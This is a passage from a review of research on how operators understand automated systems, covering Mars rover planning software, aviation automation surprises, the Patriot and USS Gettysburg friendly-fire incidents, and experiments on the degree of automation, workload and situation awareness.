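When an activity will not fit, operators can also use a tool that shows and explains the steps by which the scheduler on the ground built its schedule. This is close to what Bresina and colleagues found most lacking in MAPGEN. However, the tool explains the schedule made on Earth, and the rover may later make a different one.

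JPL relied on people as well as displays. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) describes a temporary role for an expert on the planner's behaviour, who worked alongside the operators for about six months. More than 150 staff trained beforehand. At first the planner could move activities earlier or later but had to keep them in order. Once operators were used to it, JPL let it reorder activities and add optional ones.

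The engineer who sat with the Atacama scientists had the job of explaining the software. Chan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Skills for Hard Missions*, saw people doing this informally when they observed Perseverance's operations for five Martian days. They coded 585 exchanges among about 45 people and identified 19 useful kinds of behaviour. One, which they named "Black Box Opener", was explaining to colleagues how particular machines and algorithms work. The observations took place about two years into operations, probably before the onboard planner took over, so the need for such explanations seems to predate the planner.

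Chien reports that in almost two years of use no anomaly had forced the operators to return to the old system. Waldram counts 25 anomaly reports related to the new system by early 2025, about 15% of the mission's total for the period. He notes that staff caught far more of the issues on the ground than on the rover. One scientist was pleased when the rover unexpectedly filmed dust devils two hours earlier than planned, because it was a better time to see them.

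This record is consistent with the Atacama study because the two programs make different decisions. Zoë's software interpreted images and chose what to measure. Simple Planner mostly schedules activities within limits operators set, and JPL assured the scientists that they still controlled the content of their activities. An operator who has already approved a range of times has less need to know why the rover picked one of them.

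The accounts also come from people who built or introduced the system, and they contain no measurements of how well operators understood it. Connell and colleagues do say that winning agreement and trust was often harder than developing the software, and that extra capabilities can make software worse if they add to operators' mental load. Waldram reports that each day's planning took 6.5 hours on average, against a goal of five. Without a comparable figure for the old system, this is weak evidence about whether the planner reduced workload.

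Operators also have difficulty conveying their intentions to the software. Chan, Argueta and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up*, interviewed ten people who had worked on the Curiosity and Perseverance rovers. They found that the intent behind a plan took shape gradually, through many exchanges between scientists and engineers, and was hard to draw out of them. They expected this to get harder as rovers made more decisions on board. Zoë had no representation of why the scientists wanted a measurement, so it could not check whether its choices served their purpose. Simple Planner avoids part of the difficulty by using information that operators can state precisely, such as time windows and which activities must come first.

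More recently, JPL has tried handing over part of the route planning too. *Perseverance Rover Completes First AI Planned Drive on Mars* describes two drives, on 8 and 10 December 2025, for which generative AI created the waypoints, which rover planners typically do by hand. Universe Today's *NASA Let AI Drive The Perseverance Rover For Two Days* reports that the planners use data from the drive to see why the rover chose its path. The planners would need a separate explanation for why the AI put the waypoints where it did.

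## Incident records and pilot surveys: automation that surprised its operators

Airline pilots may have only seconds to make sense of their automation, whereas the scientists working with Zoë could spend days puzzling over what the rover had done. Since the 1980s, researchers have collected pilots' accounts of automation surprises, in which an automated system does something its operator did not expect.

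Many of these surprises involve the flight management system, a set of computers and controls that can fly an airliner along a route the crew has entered. In some modes it follows targets from the stored flight plan, and in others it holds a speed, heading or altitude that the pilot has set on a panel. It changes mode by itself in some situations, for example when the aircraft reaches a target altitude.

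### What pilots did not know about their automation

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline and received 135 replies. They reused two statements from a survey by Wiener and got broadly similar results. In Wiener's survey, about 55% of experienced Boeing 757 pilots agreed that the automation still surprised them. In the new survey, 45% agreed that the system still had modes and features they did not understand, and 39% disagreed. Among pilots who had come from conventional cockpits, 54% agreed, compared with 11% of the 19 who had flown in a computerised cockpit before.

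The pilots also described particular incidents. In 38 reports, the problem was how the computer calculated a climb or descent, usually because the pilot could not picture the planned path. Another 28 reports concerned mode changes that the pilot had not commanded. A further 54 described problems with entering data, mostly because the airline was using three versions of the software that needed different formats.

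One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control stopped their climb at 29,000. They did not enter the new cruising altitude, so the aircraft stayed level when it reached the point where its displays showed the descent starting. By the time they worked out why, their speed had dropped from 280 to 190 knots. When they started the descent themselves, the computer made the aircraft descend at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path, which set off an air traffic control alert.

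Only 15% of the pilots replied, and those with something to report may have been more likely to reply. A questionnaire can also miss gaps in understanding that pilots don't know they have. Sarter and Woods therefore put 20 pilots through an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the aircraft for an airline, and six were finishing their training on it.

Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had difficulty with any routine task, such as changing the route. Unusual events were much harder. Just before take-off, for example, the researchers asked each pilot how to abandon the take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots the automatic throttle is still driving the engines to take-off power, and unless the pilot disconnects it, the levers move forward again after being pulled back. Sixteen pilots left out the disconnection, and one of the four who included it did not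 know what it was for. In the debriefing, some pilots made comments such as "I never knew that I did not know this."

The pilots were describing what they would do, and a few argued afterwards that they could have held the levers back by hand. Still, the study shows that people can operate a system competently for years without being able to predict what it will do next in an unusual situation. It had no comparison group flying the same route in an older cockpit, so it does not show that automation made the pilots' understanding worse.

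Sarter and Woods also describe how automation had redistributed the crew's workload. They borrow Wiener's term "clumsy automation" for equipment that saves effort when the crew has little to do and adds work when they are busy. Experienced pilots limited this by using a simpler mode when time was short. When asked to join a new course at low altitude, 13 of the 14 experienced pilots used a simple mode on the panel, while five of the six trainees programmed the computer. For an unplanned descent at high altitude, which allowed more time, 11 of the 14 experienced pilots programmed the computer. The rover planners who avoided "plan all" similarly chose less automation than the software offered, although the pilots' main concern was time.

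### How a mode error happens

A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is wrong in the mode the system is actually in. Sarter and Woods illustrate it with the crash of an airliner at Bangalore in 1990:

1. The aircraft came within 200 feet of the altitude the crew had set, and the system switched to a mode for capturing that altitude.
2. The pilot selected a lower altitude.
3. In the capture mode, this selection also activated a mode called "open descent", which puts the engines at idle and ignores altitude limits in the flight plan.
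4. With no power, the system could keep the selected speed only by descending steeply. The crew discovered the problem 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not realise how close the aircraft was to its earlier target, so he had no reason to expect or look for a mode change. They also argue that the usual definition of mode error is too narrow for automation that can act on its own for long periods, because an operator who is mistaken about the mode can get into trouble by doing nothing.

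*S-92 helicopter EPGWS warning during night approach over water* (Australian Transport Safety Bureau, 2026) describes an incident off Western Australia on the night of 1 February 2025. The helicopter's captain had set the autopilot to descend from 1,500 feet and level off at 660. During the descent, the captain tried to select a mode that holds the heading but pressed the vertical speed key by mistake. This cancelled the instruction to level off and commanded a continuous descent of 500 feet a minute.

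At that rate, the helicopter took less than a minute to drop from 660 feet to 220, where an automatic system warned the crew that they were too low. The copilot was calculating a take-off speed and the captain was adjusting a searchlight, so neither was watching the altitude. The helicopter got as low as 152 feet before they climbed away.

### Wrong models and missing information

Knowing the autopilot better would probably not have helped the helicopter crew much, because they had no reason to think they had changed its mode. Mauro's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* distinguishes surprises that come from a wrong mental model of the system from those that come from inadequate information about its current state. Training can correct a wrong model, but a pilot who lacks current information needs a display that shows it clearly, or more time to look.

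Flight Safety Foundation (2008) quotes Boeing researchers on both problems. Some pilots had the wrong model, assuming that every vertical navigation mode takes its target altitudes from the flight plan. Pilots also failed to detect 30–40% of the mode changes shown on their main flight display, even though a green box briefly highlights each change. Norman's crews similarly overlooked the turned control wheel.

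To tell the two causes apart, we can ask whether a clear message about the system's state would have been enough. The aborted take-off was mainly a knowledge problem, because the display already showed the throttle mode but most pilots did not know what it implied. Later in the same simulation, the researchers cut the radio signal that guides the descent to the runway. Some symbols then vanished from the display, and some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. A plain warning would have helped, but about half of the pilots also did not know what the failure would do to the aircraft, so they would have needed training as well.

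The causes can also worsen each other. If the display shows little of what the system is doing, pilots get few chances to discover that they have misunderstood it.

The ATSB's account suggests that physical changes to the panel can also help. The helicopter's panel lighting made it hard to tell two kinds of key apart at night. Newer panels have a raised barrier between the rows, which prevents some wrong selections without any explanation to the pilot.

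### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and can fire missiles at them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

US Central Command's investigation into the loss of the Tornado concluded that the aircraft's friend-or-foe transponder had failed, which led Patriot to misidentify it, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The investigation found that the Patriot crew had fired in perceived self-defence, had followed their procedures and had not been negligent. The Times reported in *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) that the Patriot crew had 60 seconds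 to decide.

An Army board of inquiry complained that Patriot crews practised "rote drills versus the exercise of high-level judgment", as quoted in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007). Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on a separate study of the incidents at a general's request. His team read the boards' documents, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train. He reports that earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but that this knowledge was not incorporated into training or operating procedures.

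Hawley goes beyond these findings to explain the shootdowns. He argues that designers automated functions without working out what the crew would still have to do, and that the Army's culture then taught crews to react quickly and trust the system without question. He presents this as a broad account of how the situation arose, not a reconstruction of what each operator did. His account is persuasive about the organisation but cannot establish what the two crews were thinking.

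Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, place more weight on Patriot's automatic mode, which fires unless the operator vetoes the decision within about 15 seconds. They note that crews usually left the system in this mode and that people believed the mode had caused the shootdowns. However, Central Command found that the Patriot crew fired at the Tornado in perceived self-defence, which sounds more like a decision to shoot than a failure to veto.

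The crews may have been mistaken without feeling confused. They could have said what Patriot had identified and what it would do next, and been wrong only about how far to trust it. If asked beforehand, they might well have said they understood the system. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US defence secretary, recommended giving operators more awareness and control of engagements and training them on confusing scenarios that contain surprises. These measures address both causes, but Hawley's account suggests that crews first needed to know that the classifications could be wrong.

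### A friendly aircraft shown as "unknown"

On 22 December 2024, during an attack by Houthi forces, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Nobody died. The War Zone reports in *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* that the ship had identified the jet as an anti-ship cruise missile.

The Navy released its investigation in December 2025. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship's friend-or-foe system had been failing for weeks and that the data link between ships and aircraft had regular outages. The Washington Times (2025) adds that a new shift took over the combat centre while the jets were returning to their carrier. The new operators did not know that the friend-or-foe system was faulty, so they could not tell why the jets appeared on their screens as "unknown".

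The Gettysburg's new shift did not know about that day's faults, whereas the Patriot crews had been unaware of a standing weakness in their system. The shift could have learned of the faults from a thorough handover or an on-screen warning that the identification system was unreliable. That knowledge might not have been enough, since the investigators found that the crew also had other evidence that the aircraft were friendly. In its summary, the U.S. Navy blames too little joint training with the rest of the carrier group, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and poor cohesion across the group. The Aviationist reports in *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) that the Navy also spent $55 million correcting deficiencies in the ship's Aegis weapon system.

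### How often surprises do harm

Most automation surprises are more common and less severe than these cases. *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017) draws on a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots that de Boer and Hurts first reported in *Automation surprise*. It estimates that a pilot experiences about three surprises a year, or roughly one per hundred flights, based on the median of 28 flights a month. About 90% of the surprises did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one damaged the aircraft. Of the 180 pilots who described their latest surprise, 59% said that it had not changed their trust in the automation.

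The estimate leaves out changes that pilots never noticed, which may be numerous if Boeing's figures are right. The survey is also less clear about causes. Pilots blamed a malfunction in 63% of cases. *Models of Automation Surprise* counts these as failures to understand the system, on the grounds that aircraft systems rarely malfunction. That classification may often be right, but nobody checked the individual events.

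### What incident records leave out

Investigators start from a failure and ask whether the crew understood the automation. To learn whether poor understanding makes failure more likely, they would also need to know how many crews understand just as little on flights that end safely. The simulator study suggests the number could be large. If a pilot had crashed after abandoning a take-off with the automatic throttle connected, an investigator could reasonably have listed the pilot's ignorance of the throttle as a cause. Yet 16 of the 20 pilots in the study had not disconnected it either. Their ignorance was a hazard, but it would hardly ever have mattered, because pilots rarely abandon a take-off at that speed.

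The two Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft were among 11 engagements in which US units fired. The other nine destroyed ballistic missiles, and SpaceNews reports that the Defense Science Board called Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success" despite the shootdowns. Crews in those nine engagements may have accepted the system's classification just as readily and understood it no better. The 11 engagements also exclude all the friendly aircraft that Patriot tracked and did not attack, so they provide only a partial denominator for an error rate.

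The records also do not show how many accidents automation prevented. Mauro considers its overall effect on aviation largely positive because it has greatly reduced errors caused by tired pilots, but a flight on which the autopilot prevents such an error seldom produces a report. The helicopter incident is an exception, since investigators could see that one automated system flew the helicopter down towards the sea and another warned the crew in time. To respond, the pilots only needed to know that they were too low, not how the system had worked it out.

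## Experiments that vary how much the software decides

Experimenters can give people the same task several times, change how much of it the software decides, and compare how well people understand the situation. Accident investigators cannot make this comparison because they cannot rerun a flight with less automation.

### Four levels of autonomy in a block-moving game

Johnson and colleagues used this method to test their prediction that software becomes less of a burden but more opaque as it decides more. In their game, Blocks World for Teams, two players collect coloured blocks from nine rooms and deliver them to a drop zone in a set order. A student played with a software agent that took the student's orders. Neither player could see the other, and each saw only the blocks in the room they were in.

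The 24 students, from Delft University of Technology, practised until they were proficient and then played once at each of four levels.

| Level | What the student told the agent | What the agent decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each single step, such as going to a room, entering it or picking up a block | Nothing |
| 2 | Longer sequences, such as going to a room and entering it | Nothing |
| 3 | To find a colour, or to deliver it | Which room to search next |
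| 4 | To achieve the goal | Which colour to go for, whether to search or deliver, and where to search |

The agent never made a mistake, so students could not have done badly because they trusted faulty software. It remembered every room it had visited and searched the nearest unvisited one, as most human players did. Students had to use the highest-level commands available, so they could not steer a capable agent step by step.

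The agent reported only that it had finished a task, not which blocks it had seen or which colour it was going for. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues point out in *RT4T* that the first decision they automated, at level 3, therefore left both players less well informed. The student no longer knew where the agent would search, and the agent chose a room without knowing what the student had already seen.

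### Less burden, more opacity

After the last game, the students ranked the four levels of autonomy by how demanding the agent was to work with and by how aware they had been of what it was doing and would do next. As autonomy increased, the students gave fewer commands and found the agent less demanding but more opaque.

Johnson and colleagues analysed the rankings with the Friedman test, which checks whether people's rankings agree more than they would by chance. With four levels, random rankings would produce a test statistic above 7.8 only 5% of the time. The statistic was 34.2 for burden and 49.7 for opacity, so neither pattern is plausibly due to chance.

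The size of this statistic depends on the number of participants. Dividing it by its largest possible value gives a measure of agreement called Kendall's *W*, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings):

$$W = \frac{\chi^2}{N(k-1)}$$

Here *N* is the 24 students and *k* is the four levels, so the largest possible value is 72. *W* is about 0.48 for burden and 0.69 for opacity, so the students agreed more about which levels were opaque than about which were burdensome. One reason students gave for preferring level 3 was its "low burden", although level 4 needed fewer commands, so some of them may have counted more than commands as burden. Johnson and colleagues suggest that there may be kinds of burden other than giving the agent its tasks.

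*W* measures how closely the students agreed on the order of the levels, not how large the differences were. If every student had found each level only slightly more opaque than the one before, *W* for opacity would still have been 1.

### Whether the team did worse

The theory also predicts that performance peaks before full autonomy. Average completion time improved at first and then worsened at level 4, but the differences between levels were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). Times varied by about 160 seconds from one game to the next, while a typical mistake, such as both players fetching the same colour, added perhaps 30 seconds.

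Johnson and colleagues add that 83% of the students (20 of 24) were not fastest at level 4. This is not strong evidence, because there were four levels. If the level had made no difference, we would still expect 75% of the students (18 of 24) to be fastest at one of the other three.

The errors are more informative. The agent blocked the student from entering a room far more often at level 4 than at any other level, which suggests that the two were coordinating badly. They also spent time carrying blocks of the same colour, although the goal never needed two. This hardly happened at the lower levels, but there the student chose the colours for both players, so the agent could not duplicate the student's work. Teams lost ten blocks in all, five at level 4 and three at level 1, by dropping them in the corridor or delivering them out of order. Johnson and colleagues attribute the level 4 losses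 to opacity and the level 1 losses to workload, which is plausible, but ten losses are too few to show a pattern.

When asked which team had performed best, 63% of the students chose level 3 and 17% chose level 4. They also preferred level 3 as the agent to play with again. Their reasons included being able to anticipate the agent and having it work automatically while they kept control. These answers came from the same final questionnaire as the opacity rankings, so a student who found the level 4 agent annoying may have marked it down on every question.

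### How far the game supports the theory

The experiment is good evidence that burden fell and that students felt less informed, but weaker evidence that they knew less. Nobody stopped the game to ask students where the agent was or what it would do next, and the students ranked their awareness from memory after playing all four levels. The blocked doors do suggest that students were right to feel less informed.

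The effects of autonomy are also hard to separate from those of the agent's silence. At level 1, students knew what the agent was doing because they had just ordered it. At level 4, they could only have learned this from the agent, which the researchers had deliberately designed not to report it. The researchers defend this design as realistic because many systems in use are just as opaque. But they included no version of level 4 in which the agent announced which colour it was fetching, so the experiment does not test whether communication would have restored awareness or performance.

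In a second experiment, twelve people played the game in human teams of various sizes and could talk freely. About 60% of what they told each other concerned where blocks were or how far they had got. This share rose when the order of the colours was more complicated and the players depended on each other more. So people choose to exchange the information that the agent withheld, although the researchers did not compare these teams with silent ones.

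The agent was also a teammate with its own work to do, whereas a decision aid gives its answer to an operator, who can check it before acting. The students' main difficulty was not knowing what the agent had decided, which someone using a decision aid usually knows.

### Aids that diagnose faults

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested software of this second type. Their participants supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system ran by itself until a component such as a valve or sensor broke. The operator then had to identify the fault, order the right repair, and control the affected part by hand for the minute the repair took.

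The 56 participants, all engineering students, spent a day learning the system and operated it the next day, divided into four groups of 14. One group had no aid, a second had an aid that diagnosed the fault, and a third had an aid that also listed the actions to take. The fourth group's aid did both and then carried out the actions once the operator confirmed. Everyone worked unaided in the first and last of five 40-minute blocks, and the three aided groups had their aids in the middle three.

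The researchers told the students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check each diagnosis. The students could do this by opening the relevant readings, usually two to four. The aid was right about the first 18 faults and wrong about the 19th.

| What the aid did | Time to order the correct repair | Time oxygen was out of range | Students who followed the wrong diagnosis |
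|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed the fault | 28.3 seconds | 142.5 seconds | 6 of 14 |
| Also recommended actions | 28.5 seconds | 137.6 seconds | 7 of 14 |
| Also carried them out | 20.9 seconds | 103.1 seconds | 5 of 14 |

The aids helped while they were right. Aided students ordered the correct repair on the first try for nearly 100% of faults, compared with 91% for the unaided group. Students whose aid did everything reported the largest drop in workload. They also improved immediately at a second task, recording the carbon dioxide level every minute, while the groups with less automated aids improved more slowly.

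All three aids provided the same diagnosis, but Manzey and colleagues found that the most automated group accepted it sooner, which explains why its diagnoses were faster. For the most complicated faults, checking meant trying out control actions as well as opening readings, and these students often skipped that step, so they saved some of their time by leaving out checks they should have made.

When the aids were withdrawn, all the groups could still diagnose faults, but the students whose aid had carried out the actions were slightly worse at keeping the oxygen in range than they had been in the first block. The other aided groups had improved. The effect was weak, but it fits Bainbridge's argument that people keep a skill only by using it, since these students had kept checking diagnoses but had stopped controlling the system by hand.

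### Looking without seeing

Of the 42 aided students, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis, while only one of the 14 unaided students misidentified the same fault. This shows that the aid, rather than the difficulty of the fault, caused most of the errors. The records of the Patriot shootdowns cannot provide this comparison.

The number of students who were misled did not differ significantly between the three aids, but with 14 people in each group, the experiment could have detected only a very large difference. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier study by Sarter and Schroeder in which the degree of automation did matter. Pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft performed worse when the aid gave them wrong information than when they had no aid, and worse still when the aid recommended a response as well as identifying where the ice was.

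Of the 18 students who were misled, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. They had spent no longer than usual on each reading, whereas the students who caught the error slowed down when the readings did not fit the diagnosis.

To find out what these students had taken in, Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 students and the most automated aid. They stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the student had seen. Of the eleven students who accepted it, six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four could not report them correctly. Three of those four said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was much lower. The remaining student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

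These students knew what the aid had decided but were mistaken about the state of the life-support system. They probably did not feel confused, so a questionnaire that asked how aware they had been, like the one in the block-moving game, would probably have missed the mistake.

The second experiment also tested a simple precaution, which was to let half of the students see the aid fail once at the start of the session. Two of these 44 students followed the later wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen it fail. The students who had seen the early failure slowly regained trust as the aid went on giving correct diagnoses, but they continued to check its diagnoses almost completely.

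### When the aid is worth having

The results of the first experiment allow a rough estimate of how reliable such an aid has to be. When it was right, it raised the share of correct first repairs by about 9 percentage points, from 91% to nearly 100%. When it was wrong, it lowered that share by about 36 points, from 93% to 57%. If *r* is the proportion of faults that the aid diagnoses correctly, the aid improves accuracy overall when

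$$9r > 36(1 - r)$$

which is true when *r* is above 80%. The aid in the experiment was right about 18 faults out of 19, or 95%, so the aided students made fewer mistakes in total even though almost half of them fell for the wrong diagnosis.

This calculation counts every wrong repair as equally bad. If the faults the aid gets wrong are the dangerous ones, it needs to be much more reliable. The 57% figure also comes from the first failure the students met while using the aid, and the second experiment suggests that they would have been more careful afterwards. Still, the calculation shows why evidence that an aid misleads people does not prove they would be better off without it.

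### The trade-off across 18 experiments

In the life-support study, more automation improved routine work but made it harder for people to take over again. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by three of them and another colleague. It covers 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation (the "DOA" in the title).

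The meta-analysis used ranks because the experiments had very different tasks and measures, and few reported the size of their effects. Within each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions from least to most automated and then by each outcome, treating differences that were not statistically significant as ties. They used a correlation called Kendall's tau to measure how well each outcome ranking matched the automation ranking. Tau is +1 if the outcome rises with every step up in automation and −1 if it falls with every step.

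| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments that measured it | Average correlation | Experiments showing the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | 12 |
| Better performance on a second task | 8 | +0.29 | 3 |
| Lower self-rated workload | 12 | −0.24 | 6 |
| Lower situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 5 |
| Worse performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | 5 |

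The evidence for better routine performance is strong, but the evidence on workload is surprisingly mixed, given that saving effort is a main reason to automate. Workload clearly rose in two of the 12 experiments, and the average trend narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). The loss of situation awareness was barely significant (p = 0.049), and awareness improved in two experiments.

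The meta-analysis also defined situation awareness broadly. Besides using direct tests, it counted errors such as following wrong advice as signs of poor awareness. Manzey and colleagues' second experiment shows that operators can make such errors because they skipped a check, looked at the information without taking it in, or deliberately sided with the aid. The result is therefore only indirect evidence that operators become more confused about what the software is doing.

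The researchers thought the step that mattered most was from software that analyses information to software that selects an action. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the average correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, compared with −0.34 overall. The researchers concluded that people who must be able to take over should keep some part in choosing actions. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch ran both. The boundary may be real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the average suggests.

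### Nuclear operators whose awareness improved

Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis used students. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) doubted that the results apply to professionals doing complex work. They picked out four of the 18 experiments as closer to such work. Three of these measured situation awareness, which did not vary with the degree of automation in any of them.

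Jamieson and Skraaning also reanalysed older experiments on nuclear power plant simulators. Two of these tested software that guides operators through written procedures and can carry out some of the steps. In the first, on a French simulator, more automation made routine work more efficient but had no effect on workload, situation awareness or performance when something failed. They note that most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, and that participants did not have to use the software.

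The second experiment is harder to dismiss. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020), licensed crews carried out realistic procedures with different degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose as the software did more. Neither workload nor performance during failures changed in the way the lumberjack effect predicts.

Wickens and colleagues object that this was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect, which concerns failures of the software itself. Here, a valve in the plant failed while the software guiding the crew kept working. One would expect more help from working software to improve how a crew handles a broken valve, or at least not to harm it. Wickens and colleagues add that the study did not measure routine performance, so it could show only half of the trade-off. They also suspect that eight crews in each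 condition were too few to reveal a difference in how crews handled failures.

They also object to the awareness measure, which tested whether operators knew how important various plant readings were at a given moment. An operator can know that the state of a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. The measure did not test whether operators knew what the software was doing, either. The improvement was barely significant (p = 0.05), and about as uncertain as the opposite trend in the meta-analysis.

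In their own ratings, however, the crews reported more difficulties from being out of the loop, such as trouble carrying out the procedure, as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because the crews' measured performance had not suffered, but Wickens and colleagues think the ratings deserved more. The performance measurements and the ratings may both be correct. Software that takes over routine steps could give a crew more time to think about the plant but make the software's progress through the procedure harder to follow.

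Jamieson and Skraaning also looked for signs of confusion in a third simulator study, from 2009. Automation took a plant from a cold start to half power, and operators who were not used to such a system helped when something failed. The researchers found 17 occasions when a crew had probably lost track, but concluded on closer study that the expected drop in performance had not occurred. The study shows that people can cope with a highly automated plant, but because it had no condition with less automation, it does not show whether the automation changed their understanding.

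Jamieson and Skraaning also raise a more basic difficulty, which is that "more automation" may not have a single meaning in a real plant. For an experiment from 1998, specialists had sorted six realistic scenarios into high and low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm the sorting by measuring how many automatic devices were active, for how long, and how often the operators had done the devices' work by hand. Depending on the formula, almost any scenario could count as highly automated. The levels in the block-moving game had a clear order because each one kept the agent's tasks from the previous level and added more, but real plants contain hundreds of devices that operate at different times.

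In a reply to another researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning suggest that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so researchers should not expect experiments on one to predict behaviour in the other. If so, a handful of simulator studies in nuclear control rooms would also be a poor guide to aircraft or hospitals. In *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) review 52 papers on people and automation. They similarly caution that most of this research concerns the control of technical systems, often in emergencies, so its findings do not apply directly to software that automates business processes.

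### Further experiments on workload and awareness

Other experiments confirm that the effect on workload depends on the task. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe et al. found that perceived workload in a complex control environment fell as automation increased, both in normal running and during disruptions. Performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation, but a middle level gave much of the benefit, potentially at lower cost.

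In *Task Handoff Between Humans and Automation* (Brown, Folger and colleagues, 2021), twenty US military officers fought simulated forest fires with an automated assistant, which was really a person following a script. As the assistant became more capable, the officers put more tasks into each message and so handed over more work, but they rated their workload about the same. The scenarios also became harder as the assistant improved, so the extra help may have offset the extra difficulty. Research on driving is also mixed. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, report that some earlier studies found that partial automation changed drivers' workload for the worse, while others found workload similar to manual driving.

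*Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* describes an experiment by Marquez and Cummings with a setup close to that of a decision aid. The review reports that people performed better when the software automatically proposed a path than when they determined the path themselves, but they were significantly less aware of the situation.

Evidence from physical signs is less convincing. In *Factors Affecting the Situational Awareness of Armored Vehicle Occupants*, researchers inferred that high automation reduced awareness because people's eyelids were less open and their pupils were smaller. But in the same experiment, eyelids were also less open when people received cues through two senses instead of one, and the researchers concluded that awareness had improved. Less open eyelids cannot support both conclusions without other evidence.

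### Taking over when the software itself fails

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 204 students, divided equally between two kinds of software, did a simulated air traffic control task. The sample was much larger than in most earlier experiments. Wickens and colleagues' main objection to the nuclear study does not apply here, because the automation itself failed.

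The students had to stop aircraft from passing too close to one another. The less automated software highlighted every pair of aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude. Some of these pairs would pass safely, so the student had to judge each one and act if necessary. The more automated software found the real conflicts and resolved them by sending one aircraft higher. Both kinds dealt correctly with 24 of the 30 conflicts and missed the same six, which the student had to notice and resolve unaided.

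The students with the less automated software resolved the missed conflicts faster. This supports the lumberjack effect and fits the idea that people take over more easily if they have kept making the decisions themselves. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports a similar result from an older experiment with a weapon-release task. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task when the computer found the target but left the release to them than when it did everything.

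Griffiths and colleagues also paused the task every three minutes to ask the students about their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement. Students resolved fewer of the missed conflicts when their workload or fatigue was higher than usual for them, so software that leaves people with too much to do can also make them worse at catching its failures. They resolved more when their trust was higher than usual, which doesn't fit the view that trust makes people careless. This result also differs from an earlier experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, in which higher trust slowed people down.

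None of the questions tested whether the students knew what the software was doing. Students with the more automated version may have been slower because they had lost track of the traffic, or they may have known where every aircraft was but stopped looking for conflicts. Better communication from the software might help with the first problem but would do less for the second.

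## Experiments that build common ground through exchange with the software

Researchers can test the proposed remedy directly by letting people exchange information with the software and seeing whether they then understand more and perform better. Stubbs, Wettergreen and Nourbakhsh (2008), in *Using a Robot Proxy to Create Common Ground in Exploration Tasks*, did this with a robot proxy, a program that stands in for a distant rover while users write a plan.

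The idea came from the Atacama project. The scientists there could communicate with Zoë only twice a day, once to receive data and once to send a plan, so a faulty plan could waste a day's work. But they could spend an extra hour or two revising a plan without losing much, because the rover had already stopped for the day. A proxy would use that time to check the plan against a model of the rover.

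### How the robot proxy works

Stubbs based the exchange on the presentation and acceptance phases that Clark and Brennan describe:

1. The user presents an action, such as taking an image, along with its settings.
2. The proxy checks whether the rover can carry out the action and whether it fits the rest of the plan.
3. If the action passes, the proxy accepts it and displays evidence of the acceptance.
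4. If the action fails, the proxy displays what is wrong and requests a repair. The user can revise the action, add to it or replace it.
5. The user can request more information about the problem before making the repair.
6. The user presents the repaired action, and the loop repeats from step 2 until the proxy accepts it.

The same loop applies to all the actions at one location and to the plan as a whole.

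To make these checks, the program needs a model of the rover's shape, instruments and fields of view. It also needs the user's goals, which a list of commands does not show. In the desert, for example, the engineers once carried out only half of a series of measurements that the scientists considered worthless unless complete. Stubbs's design lets users mark such a series as all-or-nothing, set the distance between two measurements, or specify that several instruments must cover the same patch of ground.

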